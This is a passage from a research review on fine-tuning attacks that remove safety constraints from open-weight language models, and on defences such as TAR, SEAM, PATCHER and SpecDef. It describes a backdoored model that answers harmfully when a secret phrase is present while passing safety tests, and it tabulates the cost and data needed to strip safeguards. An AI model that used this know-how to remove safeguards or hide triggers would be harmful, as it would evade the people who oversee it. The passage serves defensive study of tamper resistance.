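*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several possible causes of the loss: the shallowness of safety training, its concentration in few weights, similarity between the new data and the safety data, and movement of the weights out of a "safe basin" around the aligned model. Some researchers blame a minority of examples that push the weights against their safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety training. In most cases this reduced the damage, but the attack success rate still rose above 50 percent, so removing the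 worst examples wouldn't be enough. Qi and colleagues also found more damage when they trained more aggressively than officially recommended, which may partly explain why the two teams' results differ so much.

To notice any of this, an operator needs to run several kinds of safety test before fine-tuning and repeat them afterwards. In the 2023 experiments, harmless training weakened refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than refusals on other subjects, so a test that left out those subjects would have underestimated the loss. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for auditing and repairing fine-tuned models, uses several safety tests because a single test is an unreliable summary of a model's safety. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can look aligned on questions that resemble its safety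 training while behaving badly elsewhere. It adds that long fine-tuning on harmless instructions can make models more sycophantic, which a refusal test wouldn't detect.

Testing is less reliable when the person who trained the model expects it. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2 percent of ordinary test requests, which looks close to normal, and to 63.3 percent of the same requests with the phrase added.

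Accidental damage to safeguards can be repaired with few examples, so the main difficulty for a careless operator is noticing it. After training on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues brought the attack success rate back to zero with ten safety examples, and after training on 5,000, they did so with 50. Mixing safety examples into the harmless data from the start was less effective in the 2023 experiments, where it reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 32 to about 20 percent, still above the original 5.5 percent.

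### Why so little data is enough

Ten examples can be enough because they only need to change how the model responds to requests it already understands.

Guo and colleagues looked for evidence of this inside a Llama model whose safeguards had been weakened by harmless training. The internal signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. Copying the final layer's activations from the original model into the weakened one restored 96.9 percent of its preference for refusing. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final layer's activations almost directly determine the next token, so copying them is close to copying the first word of the answer.

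They also made the damaged models begin their answers with an apology, which cut one model's attack success rate from 86 to 35 percent and another's from 60 to 2 percent. They take this as a sign that the models still had their safety training, but in the earlier experiments with refusal phrases, the same trick worked on base models that never had any. The repair with ten examples is better evidence, because a model that recovers so quickly probably hasn't lost much.

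None of this explains why harmless training disrupts refusal. If refusal depends on only a few directions in a space of billions of weights, an unrelated change should barely move the weights along them. For a random change to $n$ weights, about $d/n$ of its squared length falls within any $d$ given directions. With 1,000 directions and 8 billion weights, that is one part in 8 million.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training doesn't stay random in this way. Their explanation depends on curvature, or how the slope that training follows changes as the weights move. The first steps may avoid the sensitive directions, but curvature can bend the path towards them. Suppose this bending has strength $\gamma$. After a short time $t$, the weights have moved a distance of at least the order of $\gamma t^2$ in the sensitive directions. If $\lambda$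 measures how sharply safety falls off in those directions, the loss grows with the square of the distance:

$$\text{loss of safety} \;\gtrsim\; \lambda\,(\gamma t^2)^2 = \lambda \gamma^2 t^4$$

Doubling the training time would multiply this loss by 16, so a model could seem safe for a while and then fail suddenly. A developer who checked only that the first steps avoided the sensitive directions would miss this later failure.

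The proof assumes that the original model follows its safety training perfectly, although Springer and colleagues say weaker conditions would be enough. It also covers only small movements of the weights and only tasks whose training bends towards the sensitive directions. How often real tasks do this has to be measured. Guo and colleagues agree that safety depends on few directions, but they found that safety training made their model about a hundred times less sensitive in those directions than before. The sensitivity returned only after the harmless training, mostly in the last layers. The account may still be right about how fine-tuning changes the model, but its assumptions about the model before fine-tuning seem less secure.

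### Do models spring back?

Another explanation is that safety training never displaces what a model learned in pre-training, so any later disturbance lets the old behaviour return. Ji, Wang and colleagues call this tendency "elasticity" in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024).

Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing data. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, so its compression of a dataset shows how well it has learned it. A model of limited size can't fit all its data perfectly, and it does best overall by favouring the largest dataset. Suppose someone adds a small third dataset to the pre-training data and the safety data. Ji and colleagues prove that the model's fit to each of the first two then worsens in inverse proportion to its size:

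$$|D_{\text{pre}}| \cdot \Delta_{\text{pre}} \;\approx\; |D_{\text{safe}}| \cdot \Delta_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta$ is how much the model's fit to that dataset worsens. If the pre-training data is 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data worsens about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pre-training data. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same pull.

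This would explain why refusal fails while most abilities survive, but the theorem describes a model that learns all three datasets together. Someone who fine-tunes a model usually trains it only on the new dataset, so the pre-training data no longer competes for the model's capacity. The proof also relies on an assumption about how the data is distributed, which Ji and colleagues call their main theoretical limitation.

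Their experiments are therefore more important than the proof. In the first, they saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier and later versions to imitate each other. Imitating an earlier version produced a lower error in all 27 comparisons, though the narrowest gap was between 0.1719 and 0.1721. In the second, they trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, as one would expect if the models were returning to an earlier state. The initial decline was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

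A simpler possible explanation for those last results is that larger models and models with more pre-training learn any new behavior from fewer examples, including giving unsafe answers. The pre-training comparison also covered only one small model, at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

Later work also suggests that fine-tuning can move an aligned model back toward its base model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared a base model, its aligned version and a version misaligned by training on insecure code. The base and misaligned models assigned similarly high probabilities to a harmful text, while the aligned model assigned it a much lower one. The misaligned model may have recovered an old tendency instead of learning a new one.

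Reversing fine-tuning doesn't fully return a model to its original state. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned models and then reversed the training until their behaviour scored the same as before. The models still gave higher probabilities to the first round of training data than the original model did, and the difference was generally larger after a longer first round. A pull towards pre-training can't explain these traces by itself. The traces would help explain why ten safety examples can undo the damage to safeguards from training on a hundred harmless examples, which is hard to reconcile with a strong pull towards pre-training.

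Other results fit poorly with the theory that tampering simply returns models to their pre-trained state. In TAMPERBENCH, post-trained Llama models gave better harmful answers after tampering than their base models did, so they had kept some of the answering skill they gained in post-training. The theory predicts that they would lose this skill along with their safeguards, because both come from datasets far smaller than the pre-training data. The harmful examples used for tampering may have helped preserve the skill, since they also consist of requests and answers.

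In experiments by Guo and colleagues, more safety training did not always make a model's safeguards weaken faster. They gave some models extra safety training before the harmless fine-tuning. The attack success rate rose to 60 percent for the Llama model with 10,000 extra safety examples, compared with 75 percent for the model with no extra training and 86 percent for the one with 256 examples. They also taught models to answer questions about news articles, then fine-tuned them on the same 100 harmless examples. The Qwen model kept most of what it had gained, which suggests that the effect of a small dataset can sometimes survive later fine-tuning. The Llama model lost all of its gain and more.

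The two theories also predict different patterns of decline. Elasticity implies that most of the damage comes early, while the curvature argument implies that it starts slowly and accelerates. Under full fine-tuning, attack success rates were similar after 100 and 5,000 harmless examples, which fits a fast fall followed by a plateau. But the first measurement was at 100 examples, so a slow start could have gone unseen. For now, reversion fairly describes the direction in which models tend to move, but it explains less convincingly how fast they move, or why refusal is easier to lose than other things they learned late.

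### Three ways of removing a constraint

The table compares three ways to remove safeguards: fine-tuning, editing a penalty in a planner's objective, and detaching a separate safety adapter. The comparison applies to an attacker who holds the whole system. "Detection" means that an owner who still has the original could find the change by comparing the two versions, but there may be nobody able to do this once the attacker has a private copy.

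| | Edited objective term | Detached adapter | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Almost none, unless a learned critic or policy needs retraining | None; the system runs slightly faster | From under $0.20 (a hosted model) to under $200 (a 70-billion-parameter model) in early attacks; unpublished for the newest large models |
| Data | None for the edit itself | None | About 10 to 100 harmful examples; 100 harmless ones can also be enough |
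| Skill | Finding the right term and understanding the code | Running the main model without the adapter | Ordinary fine-tuning skill, plus some trial and error to preserve abilities; very little for someone who downloads a stripped copy |
| Lost ability | None in the route example; nobody measured it in the drug-discovery program | None; the main model scored slightly better alone | No more than 10 percent in the attacks that Hossain and colleagues counted; about 20 percent in one accident that Guo and colleagues measured |
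| Ease of detection | Easy by comparing the code or settings; a partial change may not show in behaviour | Easy, because a component is missing | Easy to see that the weights differ, but hard to tell what the change does; safety tests can miss a hidden trigger |

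## Training constraints to survive fine-tuning

A developer who plans to publish a model's weights has to make its safety constraints able to withstand fine-tuning before release. Ordinary safety training does this poorly because it rewards the current model for refusing, without accounting for how the model will behave after further training. Several research groups have therefore simulated tampering during training. They measure how unsafe the model becomes, then adjust the original weights so that the same tampering would do less harm.

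Suppose a model has weights $\theta$ and an attack turns them into $a(\theta)$. Training lowers a loss $L$, which here is a number that is high when the model behaves unsafely. Ordinary safety training lowers $L(\theta)$, while training against tampering lowers $L(a(\theta))$. Training against tampering takes much more compute, because finding $a(\theta)$ even once can take many steps of fine-tuning. The developer also has to guess what the attack will be.

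Training a model to resist fine-tuning also requires a term that preserves the model's abilities. As Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), a developer could make a model very resistant just by overwriting its weights with noise, but the model would be useless.

### TAR and the simulated attacker

Tamirisa and colleagues call their method TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. They start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, which may be easy to remove. Then they repeat the following cycle, up to 750 times:

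1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker might. A step is one update to the weights.
2. Measure how unsafe the attacked copy is. This measure is called the outer loss.
3. Calculate how to change the original weights so that a copy attacked in the same way would be safer, and average the answer over several simulated attacks.
4. Calculate how to preserve the original model's abilities, combine the two changes, apply them to the original and discard the copies.

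In symbols, TAR looks for the weights that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $L_{\text{TR}}$ is the outer loss, $\mathbb{E}_a$ is the average over simulated attacks, and the two values of $\lambda$ set the balance between resistance and ability. The ability term is

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2\big]$$

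where $x$ is a harmless text, $L_{\text{LM}}$ measures how badly the model predicts it, $h_\theta(x)$ is the model's activations as it reads the text, and $\theta_0$ is the weights before the cycles began. The term rises if the model predicts harmless text worse, or if it represents that text differently from before.

In the third step, TAR simplifies the calculation by treating $\delta$, the change an attack makes to the weights $\theta$, as fixed. Changing $\theta$ would also change $\delta$, but tracing that effect back through 64 steps of training would take too much compute. TAR calculates which way the weights should move at the attacked position, $\theta + \delta$, and moves the original weights that way.

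The results depended heavily on the choice of outer loss. Peter Henderson and colleagues had already trained an earlier type of language model against simulated attackers, using the attacker's loss with its sign reversed. The attacker trains the model to predict harmful text well, so the defender trained it to predict that text badly. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, their model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker quickly recovered. To hide dangerous knowledge, they instead rewarded the attacked model for high entropy, which means spreading its probability evenly over the possible next tokens. With this loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

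The tests of TAR mainly covered knowledge related to weapons. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 70.5 percent of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity correctly, where guessing would score 25 percent. After TAR training and then 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long, the average score was 35.2 percent. With the best of four other methods, the average after the same attacks was 61.3 percent. For chemical security and cybersecurity, TAR kept the average below 29 percent.

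The protection lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points. In the biosecurity version, they fell from 67.3 to 54.7 percent, or by nearly a fifth. An attack that lowered scores this much would exceed the 10 percent limit that Hossain and colleagues set in TAMPERBENCH.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusal than at restricting a model's knowledge. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9 percent, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10 before any attack.

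### Making harmful training damage the model

TAR is meant to keep the attacked model safe, while another approach lets the attack go ahead but makes it ruin the model. In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) trace this idea to the self-destructing models that Henderson and colleagues introduced in 2023. Henderson's team looked for weights from which a model could still learn harmless tasks but would get stuck when trained on harmful ones. Wang and colleagues argue that an intensive attack could still succeed because Henderson's method did not link the two kinds of task. Their own method, SEAM, links them through their gradients.

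A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise a loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let $g_a$ be the gradient for harmful data and $g_b$ the gradient for harmless data. If an attacker takes a small step of size $\eta$ against $g_a$, the loss on harmless tasks changes by about

$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b = -\eta\, \lVert g_a\rVert\, \lVert g_b\rVert \cos(g_a, g_b)$$

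The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With gradients of length 1 and a step size of 0.1, a cosine of 0.5 means the attacker's step lowers the harmless loss by 0.05, so the model gets slightly better at ordinary tasks. If the cosine is −0.5, the same step raises that loss by 0.05, and the damage accumulates as the attacker continues. SEAM trains the model to make the cosine as low as possible.

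The full loss has three terms:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{ul}}(\theta) + \alpha L_{\text{up}}(\theta) + \beta \cos(g_a, g_b)$$

The term $L_{\text{ul}}$ makes the model worse at producing harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps to restore that ability and does more damage to the model along the way. $L_{\text{up}}$ trains the model to refuse harmful requests. When Wang and colleagues left it out, the model's general abilities fell almost to the level of guessing before any attack. Without the cosine term, attacks barely affected those abilities, so the cosine term causes the self-destruction. Calculating exactly how to change the cosine would take too much computation for a large model, so SEAM estimates this by comparing gradients at two slightly different sets of weights. Training still takes about three times as long as it would without the cosine term.

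Before any attack, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with SEAM averaged 50.8 percent across four tests of ability, compared with 51.6 percent without it. It could also learn harmless tasks about as well as the model without SEAM. In one experiment, the researchers built the defence using seven of fourteen categories of harm and attacked the model with the other seven. The table lists the results from the weakest attack to the strongest.

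| Attack | Undefended: harmfulness (0 to 100) | Undefended: ability (%) | SEAM: harmfulness (0 to 100) | SEAM: ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentlest | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| Mild | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| Moderate | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Strong | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| Most forceful | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

SEAM comes close to a perfect defence here. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10 and its ability is above 30 percent. No attack in their main experiment compromised a SEAM model, but the gentlest attack with unfamiliar categories narrowly succeeded.

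SEAM may be more useful against accidental loss of a constraint, as when a careless operator fine-tunes a model on sensitive but harmless requests. The formula for $\Delta L_b$ works in both directions, so if harmful training makes a model worse at harmless tasks, harmless training should make it less likely to give harmful answers. The results of fine-tuning on 2,000 such requests fit this prediction reasonably well. The SEAM model still refused 98 percent of unsafe prompts, while the undefended model's refusal rate fell from 100 to 90 percent.

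SEAM's guarantee is weaker against a determined attacker than its design suggests, because it makes the gradients oppose each other at the weights the developer releases. Once an attack has moved the weights, the gradients may no longer be opposed. The experiments suggest that the opposition usually lasts long enough to damage the model. Wang and colleagues tried a few attacks adapted to their defence, and these failed, but they leave attacks that pursue a specific harmful task while preserving the model's abilities to future research. They also haven't tested SEAM on very large models.

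### PATCHER and the reused attack

TAR simulates a new attack for every update to the model, which takes so much compute that the attacks have to be short. Its simulated attacks lasted 64 steps, while most of the real attacks in its tests lasted 500. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which simulates a longer attack and uses it many times.

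PATCHER first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total displacement, $\delta$, between the original weights and the attacked ones. It then discards the copy and trains the original for 1,000 steps, adding the same $\delta$ each time to see how the model would behave after the attack. The loss is

$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \alpha\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

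where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is low when the model gives safe answers to harmful requests. The model therefore has to learn to be safe at both $\theta$ and $\theta + \delta$. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5, since training only on the attacked position sometimes made the model incoherent. After 1,000 steps they compute a new $\delta$ from the improved model, and they repeat the whole process 15 times.

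Reusing simulated attacks cuts the number of attack steps from 4.5 million to 4,500, because training runs only 15 attacks of 300 steps each instead of a new one for each of the 15,000 defence steps. On a small model, PATCHER took 2.25 hours to train, compared with one hour for ordinary safety training and 2.5 hours for TAR. A version that runs the attack and the defence at the same time took 1.55 hours.

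The obvious worry is that $\delta$ goes out of date as the model changes. The researchers address this with two bounds on the error in the direction that the defender's training follows. If the simulated attack lasts $T_{\text{train}}$ steps and the real one lasts $T_{\text{test}}$, which is at least as many, the relative error $\sigma$ satisfies approximately

$$\sigma \;\lesssim\; \eta\,\big[M_-\,T_{\text{test}} + M_+\,G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big]$$

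Here $\eta$ is the size of each training step, $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how quickly the slopes of the attacker's and defender's losses can change, and $G$ limits how steep the attacker's slope is compared with the defender's. The first part of the error comes from treating $\delta$ as fixed. The second comes from simulating too short an attack, and it disappears when the two lengths match. Reusing $\delta$ for $k$ steps adds a further error of about $\eta M_+ k$ times the first part, which is small if the defender's training doesn't move the model far.

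The experiments mostly agree with this analysis. Simulated attacks of 50 steps gave little protection. Protection improved quickly as the researchers lengthened the attacks to 300 steps, and more slowly after that. When they reused $\delta$ for 200 steps, the attack success rate after real fine-tuning was 8.8 percent. It rose to 11.0 percent with 500 steps of reuse and 18.2 percent with 1,000, so the schedule used in the main test needed less computation but was somewhat less safe.

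### Attacks that the developer didn't simulate

The main test used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three collections of harmful examples. PATCHER's simulated attacks had also drawn on one of these collections, but used different examples. The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, after each attack.

| Defence | Familiar collection | Second collection | Third collection |
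|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

With the familiar collection, PATCHER cut the attack success rate by about two-thirds compared with ordinary safety training. With the third collection, the difference was less than 5 percentage points, which may be partly chance because the results for ordinary training had a standard deviation of about 6 points between runs. PATCHER had a clearer advantage on two other sets of test requests after the same attack. On one of them, its attack success rate was 57.3 percent, compared with 71.1 percent for ordinary training.

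The likely reason is that $\delta$ describes only one kind of attack. Training on different harmful examples can move the weights in a different direction, where the model hasn't been trained to stay safe. The bounds on PATCHER's error assume that the simulated and real attacks use the same data, so they show only that a developer can prepare efficiently for a known attack.

An attacker can choose the data after the developer has released the model, so PATCHER's 71.4 percent is a better measure than the 18.2 percent of how hard the constraints are to remove. Adding the third collection to the simulated attacks would probably help against that collection, but someone could assemble another. Casper and colleagues suggest that training against more varied tampering might protect models more generally. The results on the second collection give some support to this, since PATCHER nearly halved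 the attack success rate there without having trained on that data.

Surprisingly for a method designed to resist tampering, TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in every column. But these results come from the PATCHER paper's own run of TAR, which used a much smaller model than the original TAR paper did and measured refusal, on which TAR had never done well. They are better evidence that TAR's success doesn't carry over to new settings than that TAR is generally harmful.

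### Repeating the tests on TAR

Other researchers had already found problems with TAR on the task and model it was designed for. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested TAR and RepNoise, a defence that trains a model to represent harmful material as random noise. They used the models that the original teams had released, and kept to the kind of attack that each team claimed its defence could withstand.

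Qi and colleagues' simplest change was to run the same attacks again. Fine-tuning involves some randomness, such as the order of the examples, so two runs of an attack can end differently. In the original tests of TAR, two attacks failed completely and a third recovered only part of the model's biosecurity knowledge. Qi and colleagues ran each of the three five times. The original figures fell within the range of their results, but the best run of each attack scored above 60 percent, close to the undefended model's score. An attacker can try several times and keep the best result, so a test that runs each attack once can greatly overstate the protection.

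Small differences in the fine-tuning procedure also made the attacks more reliable. Qi and colleagues found a probable reason. In the attacks that TAR resisted, the first few updates to the weights were extremely large and seemed to break the model. When training remained stable, the attack recovered most of the knowledge every time. TAR may therefore have protected the model largely by making one style of fine-tuning unstable, which is a much narrower defence than removing the knowledge.

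The TAR model apparently still had the knowledge it was trained to forget. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on material it was meant to retain, and its biosecurity score largely recovered. RepNoise failed in a similar way after training on 100 harmless examples. If the information were gone, data that didn't contain it shouldn't have been able to restore it. An early version of the TAR model even scored above 45 percent without any fine-tuning when the researchers changed the format of the questions. TAR's developers had by then found a mistake in its training data, and a corrected version no longer had this weakness.

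But the corrected version often gave garbled answers to innocent questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also lost far more ability than the original tests had suggested. Its general-knowledge score fell from 65.7 to 55.0 percent, much as Tamirisa and colleagues had reported, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4 to 4.8 percent and its coding score from 54.7 to 21.1 percent. Even before any attack, the share of harmful requests that it answered on one test rose from 4.3 to 18.8 percent, perhaps because the new training had overwritten some of its earlier training to refuse.

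Qi and colleagues also object to averaging over attacks. The original paper listed 28 attacks on the biosecurity version, 20 of which were variations on one approach, and reported the mean. Two of the 28 trained an adapter, and the paper's own results showed that these largely defeated TAR. If 26 attacks left a model at 25 percent accuracy, which is chance, and two brought it back to 65 percent, the average would be about 28 percent. The defense would look almost completely successful, even though an attacker needs only one attack that works.

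The claims for TAR have since become more modest. Qi and colleagues report a claim that it resists up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In the current version of the TAR paper, which cites Qi and colleagues, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to "hundreds" of steps and acknowledge that resistance to adapter training varies. They argue that developers can patch such weaknesses as they find them, and they added some of their test attacks after those attacks had broken earlier versions. Patching is a sensible way to improve a defence, but it works only before release.

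### What a claim of durability should say

Other defences besides TAR have also done worse in independent tests than in the papers that proposed them. Casper and colleagues observe that such papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers test the defences, the best result is resistance to only several hundred training steps. In TAMPERBENCH's main comparison, every defended model, including TAR's, failed against at least one attack.

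Part of this gap may come from the units. A step usually processes several examples. At 32 per step, 10,000 examples take only about 313 steps, so a claim in examples can be consistent with a much lower measurement in steps. But units can't explain the whole gap, because TAR's earlier claim of 5,000 was already in steps, and Qi and colleagues defeated it with attacks of 1,000 steps.

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers say exactly which attacks a defence withstands, and compare this with the ratings for household safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because its limits are clear. Defences built against fine-tuning can fail against attacks that involve no training, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* and *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* both report, so a rating for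 resistance to fine-tuning would need to state that it covers nothing else.

Even an accurate count of the fine-tuning steps a defence withstands is little help in judging whether the defence would deter anyone. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable harmful data could be a greater obstacle, but they consider it unclear how much of one.

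The cost of breaking a safeguard also falls as computing gets cheaper. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates how much breaking a safeguard would have to cost today for the cost to stay above $10,000 for three years. The answer is about $27,000 if only hardware improves, by a factor of 1.4 a year, and about $700,000 if better algorithms raise that factor to 4.2. The lower figure seems the better guide to the cost of fine-tuning an existing model, because better methods for training new models won't necessarily make an old one cheaper to alter. But those methods would make it cheaper to train an equally capable model with no safeguards.

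## Reshaping the weights to slow retraining

TAR, SEAM and PATCHER prepare a model for the kinds of harmful training that its developer has examples of, but an attacker can choose another kind. Rosati and colleagues propose changing a model's weights, without changing its current answers, so that further training of any kind is very slow or breaks the model. The method relies on a mathematical link between the size of a model's weights and how fast it can learn.

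### Why steep curvature slows training

Training moves the weights downhill on the loss in steps. Curvature is how quickly the slope, or gradient, changes as the weights move. Where the curvature is high, a long step can overshoot the bottom of a valley and land higher on the other side.

Suppose the loss along one direction is $\tfrac12 c x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the best value and $c$ is the curvature. The slope is $cx$, so a training step of size $\eta$ changes $x$ to

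$$x - \eta c x = (1 - \eta c)\,x$$

If the step size $\eta$ is $1/c$, one step reaches the bottom. If $\eta$ is greater than $2/c$, every step ends farther from the bottom than it began, and training diverges. Gradient descent, the simplest form of training, uses one step size for all of a model's billions of directions. The steepest direction limits that step size, so progress in the shallow directions is slow.

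The smoothness constant $L$ is the fastest that the slope can change anywhere, so it is at least as large as the highest curvature. With a step size of $1/L$, gradient descent is certain to find a point where the slope is no greater than $\epsilon$ within

$$k = \frac{L^2\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

steps, where $\theta_0$ is the starting weights and $\theta_*$ is a point where the slope is zero. Making $L$ ten times larger makes this number 100 times larger. For simple bowl-shaped losses, a faster method exists whose number of steps grows only with the square root of $L$. Both results give a number of steps that is enough, which isn't proof that training will need that many.

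A defender could also try to increase the distance $\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert$, but a pre-trained model already starts close to good weights for most tasks. The defender could instead try to trap training in a valley with a high loss, but such valleys are rare and very hard to find. Rosati and colleagues therefore chose to increase $L$.

They do this through singular values. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which stretches the input by different amounts in different directions, and the singular values are those amounts. The matrix $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, which has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, doubles the first number in its input and leaves the second alone, so its singular values are 2 and 1. For common types of network, Rosati and colleagues derive a lower limit on the highest curvature:

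$$\sigma_1(H) \;\ge\; q\,\sigma_1(W)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the full table of curvatures, $W$ is the weights of one layer, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of each. The factor $q$ depends on the rest of the network, including how well the directions stretched by different layers line up. If they line up badly, $q$ can be close to zero and the limit is of little use to a defender. In tests on a small network, raising the largest singular value of one layer from 1 to 5,000 raised the highest curvature from an average of 1.5 to about 3,500.

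### Stretching a layer without changing the output

The method, SpecDef (short for Spectral Deformation), multiplies some of a layer's singular values by a large number, then adds a compensating layer that shrinks the same directions by the same factor.

Take the layer $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, followed by a layer that changes nothing, $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$. SpecDef could replace them with $\mathrm{diag}(200,1)$ followed by $\mathrm{diag}(0.01,1)$. The combined effect is the same:

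$$\mathrm{diag}(1,1)\;\mathrm{diag}(2,1) \;=\; \mathrm{diag}(0.01,1)\;\mathrm{diag}(200,1) \;=\; \mathrm{diag}(2,1)$$

With an input of $(3, 5)$, the original first layer produces $(6, 5)$ and the new one produces $(600, 5)$. The compensating layer turns $(600, 5)$ back into $(6, 5)$, so the two versions have identical outputs.

They behave very differently in training. Suppose someone trains only the second layer. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, give the curvature of a layer trained on top of a fixed layer $A$ as

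$$H = A^\top K A$$

where $K$ describes how much the input data vary in each direction. If they vary equally in both, the curvatures are the squares of the first layer's singular values. They are 4 and 1 in the original and 40,000 and 1 after SpecDef. The largest stable step is 2 divided by the highest curvature, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.00005, a 10,000-fold drop.

SpecDef hasn't altered the second direction, but learning slows there too. With a step size of $1/L$, each step originally removed a quarter of the remaining error in that direction, so the error halved in fewer than three steps. After the change, each step removes only 1/40,000 of the remaining error, and halving it takes about 28,000 steps.

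In the first direction, a single step of $1/L$ still removes the whole error. If an attacker's goal needed a change only in that direction, SpecDef wouldn't slow the attack at all. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to curvature-based defences in general. The classical formula for training speed gives only the worst case, so making the worst case slower doesn't necessarily make training slow.

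In their main experiments, Rosati and colleagues changed five randomly chosen layers of a language model and multiplied the 25 largest singular values in each. Even with a multiplier of a billion, the model's scores on standard tests of ability changed by at most about one point. The method involves no training, so it takes the developer far less computation than TAR. Treating ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B took less than 15 seconds. But treating every layer can double the size of the model, and everyone who runs it then needs more computing resources.

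### Retraining models that had unlearned something

The main test concerned unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge, here knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Rosati and colleagues retrained unlearned models with 8 billion parameters on that subject for up to 510 steps. They counted the steps until each model answered more than 60 percent of a separate set of questions correctly. The table gives averages over three runs at three of the five strengths of training they tried. ELM, RMU and GradDiff are unlearning methods.

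| Model | Score before retraining | Gentlest training | Medium | Most forceful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 48% | 93 steps | 20 steps | 10 steps |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 30 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | not within 510 | 33 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | not within 510 | 30 | 33 |
| GradDiff | 23% | not within 510 | 90 | 50 |
| TAR | 29% | not within 510 | 76 | 66 |
| ELM with SpecDef (multiplier 10,000) | 20% | model broke at about step 10 | model broke at about step 10 | model broke at about step 10 |

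TAR protects a model much better against gentle retraining than against forceful retraining. Under the gentlest training, the model's score had risen only to 31 percent after 510 steps, but more forceful training overcame the defence in 66. That is about three times as many steps as ELM withstood, though still very few. Every earlier method in the comparison failed at some strength of training, although a model trained from the start on filtered data lasted 126 steps under the most forceful training.

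The SpecDef entries mean that within ten steps the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had at least doubled in every run. The model had not relearned the material by then, as its score on the biology questions was still 20 percent or lower. Rosati and colleagues count this as a successful defence because an attacker wants a working model.

The result is impressive, but it doesn't measure how long a patient attacker would need, because the table covers only training strengths that work on an ordinary model. The theory predicts that a model with SpecDef would remain stable if the training steps were small enough, and tests on an image generator suggest that such small steps can sometimes still teach a model something. SpecDef with a multiplier of 10,000 or 100,000 failed to stop the gentlest training from restoring an artistic style that developers had erased,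 though a multiplier of a million gave some protection at every strength tested.

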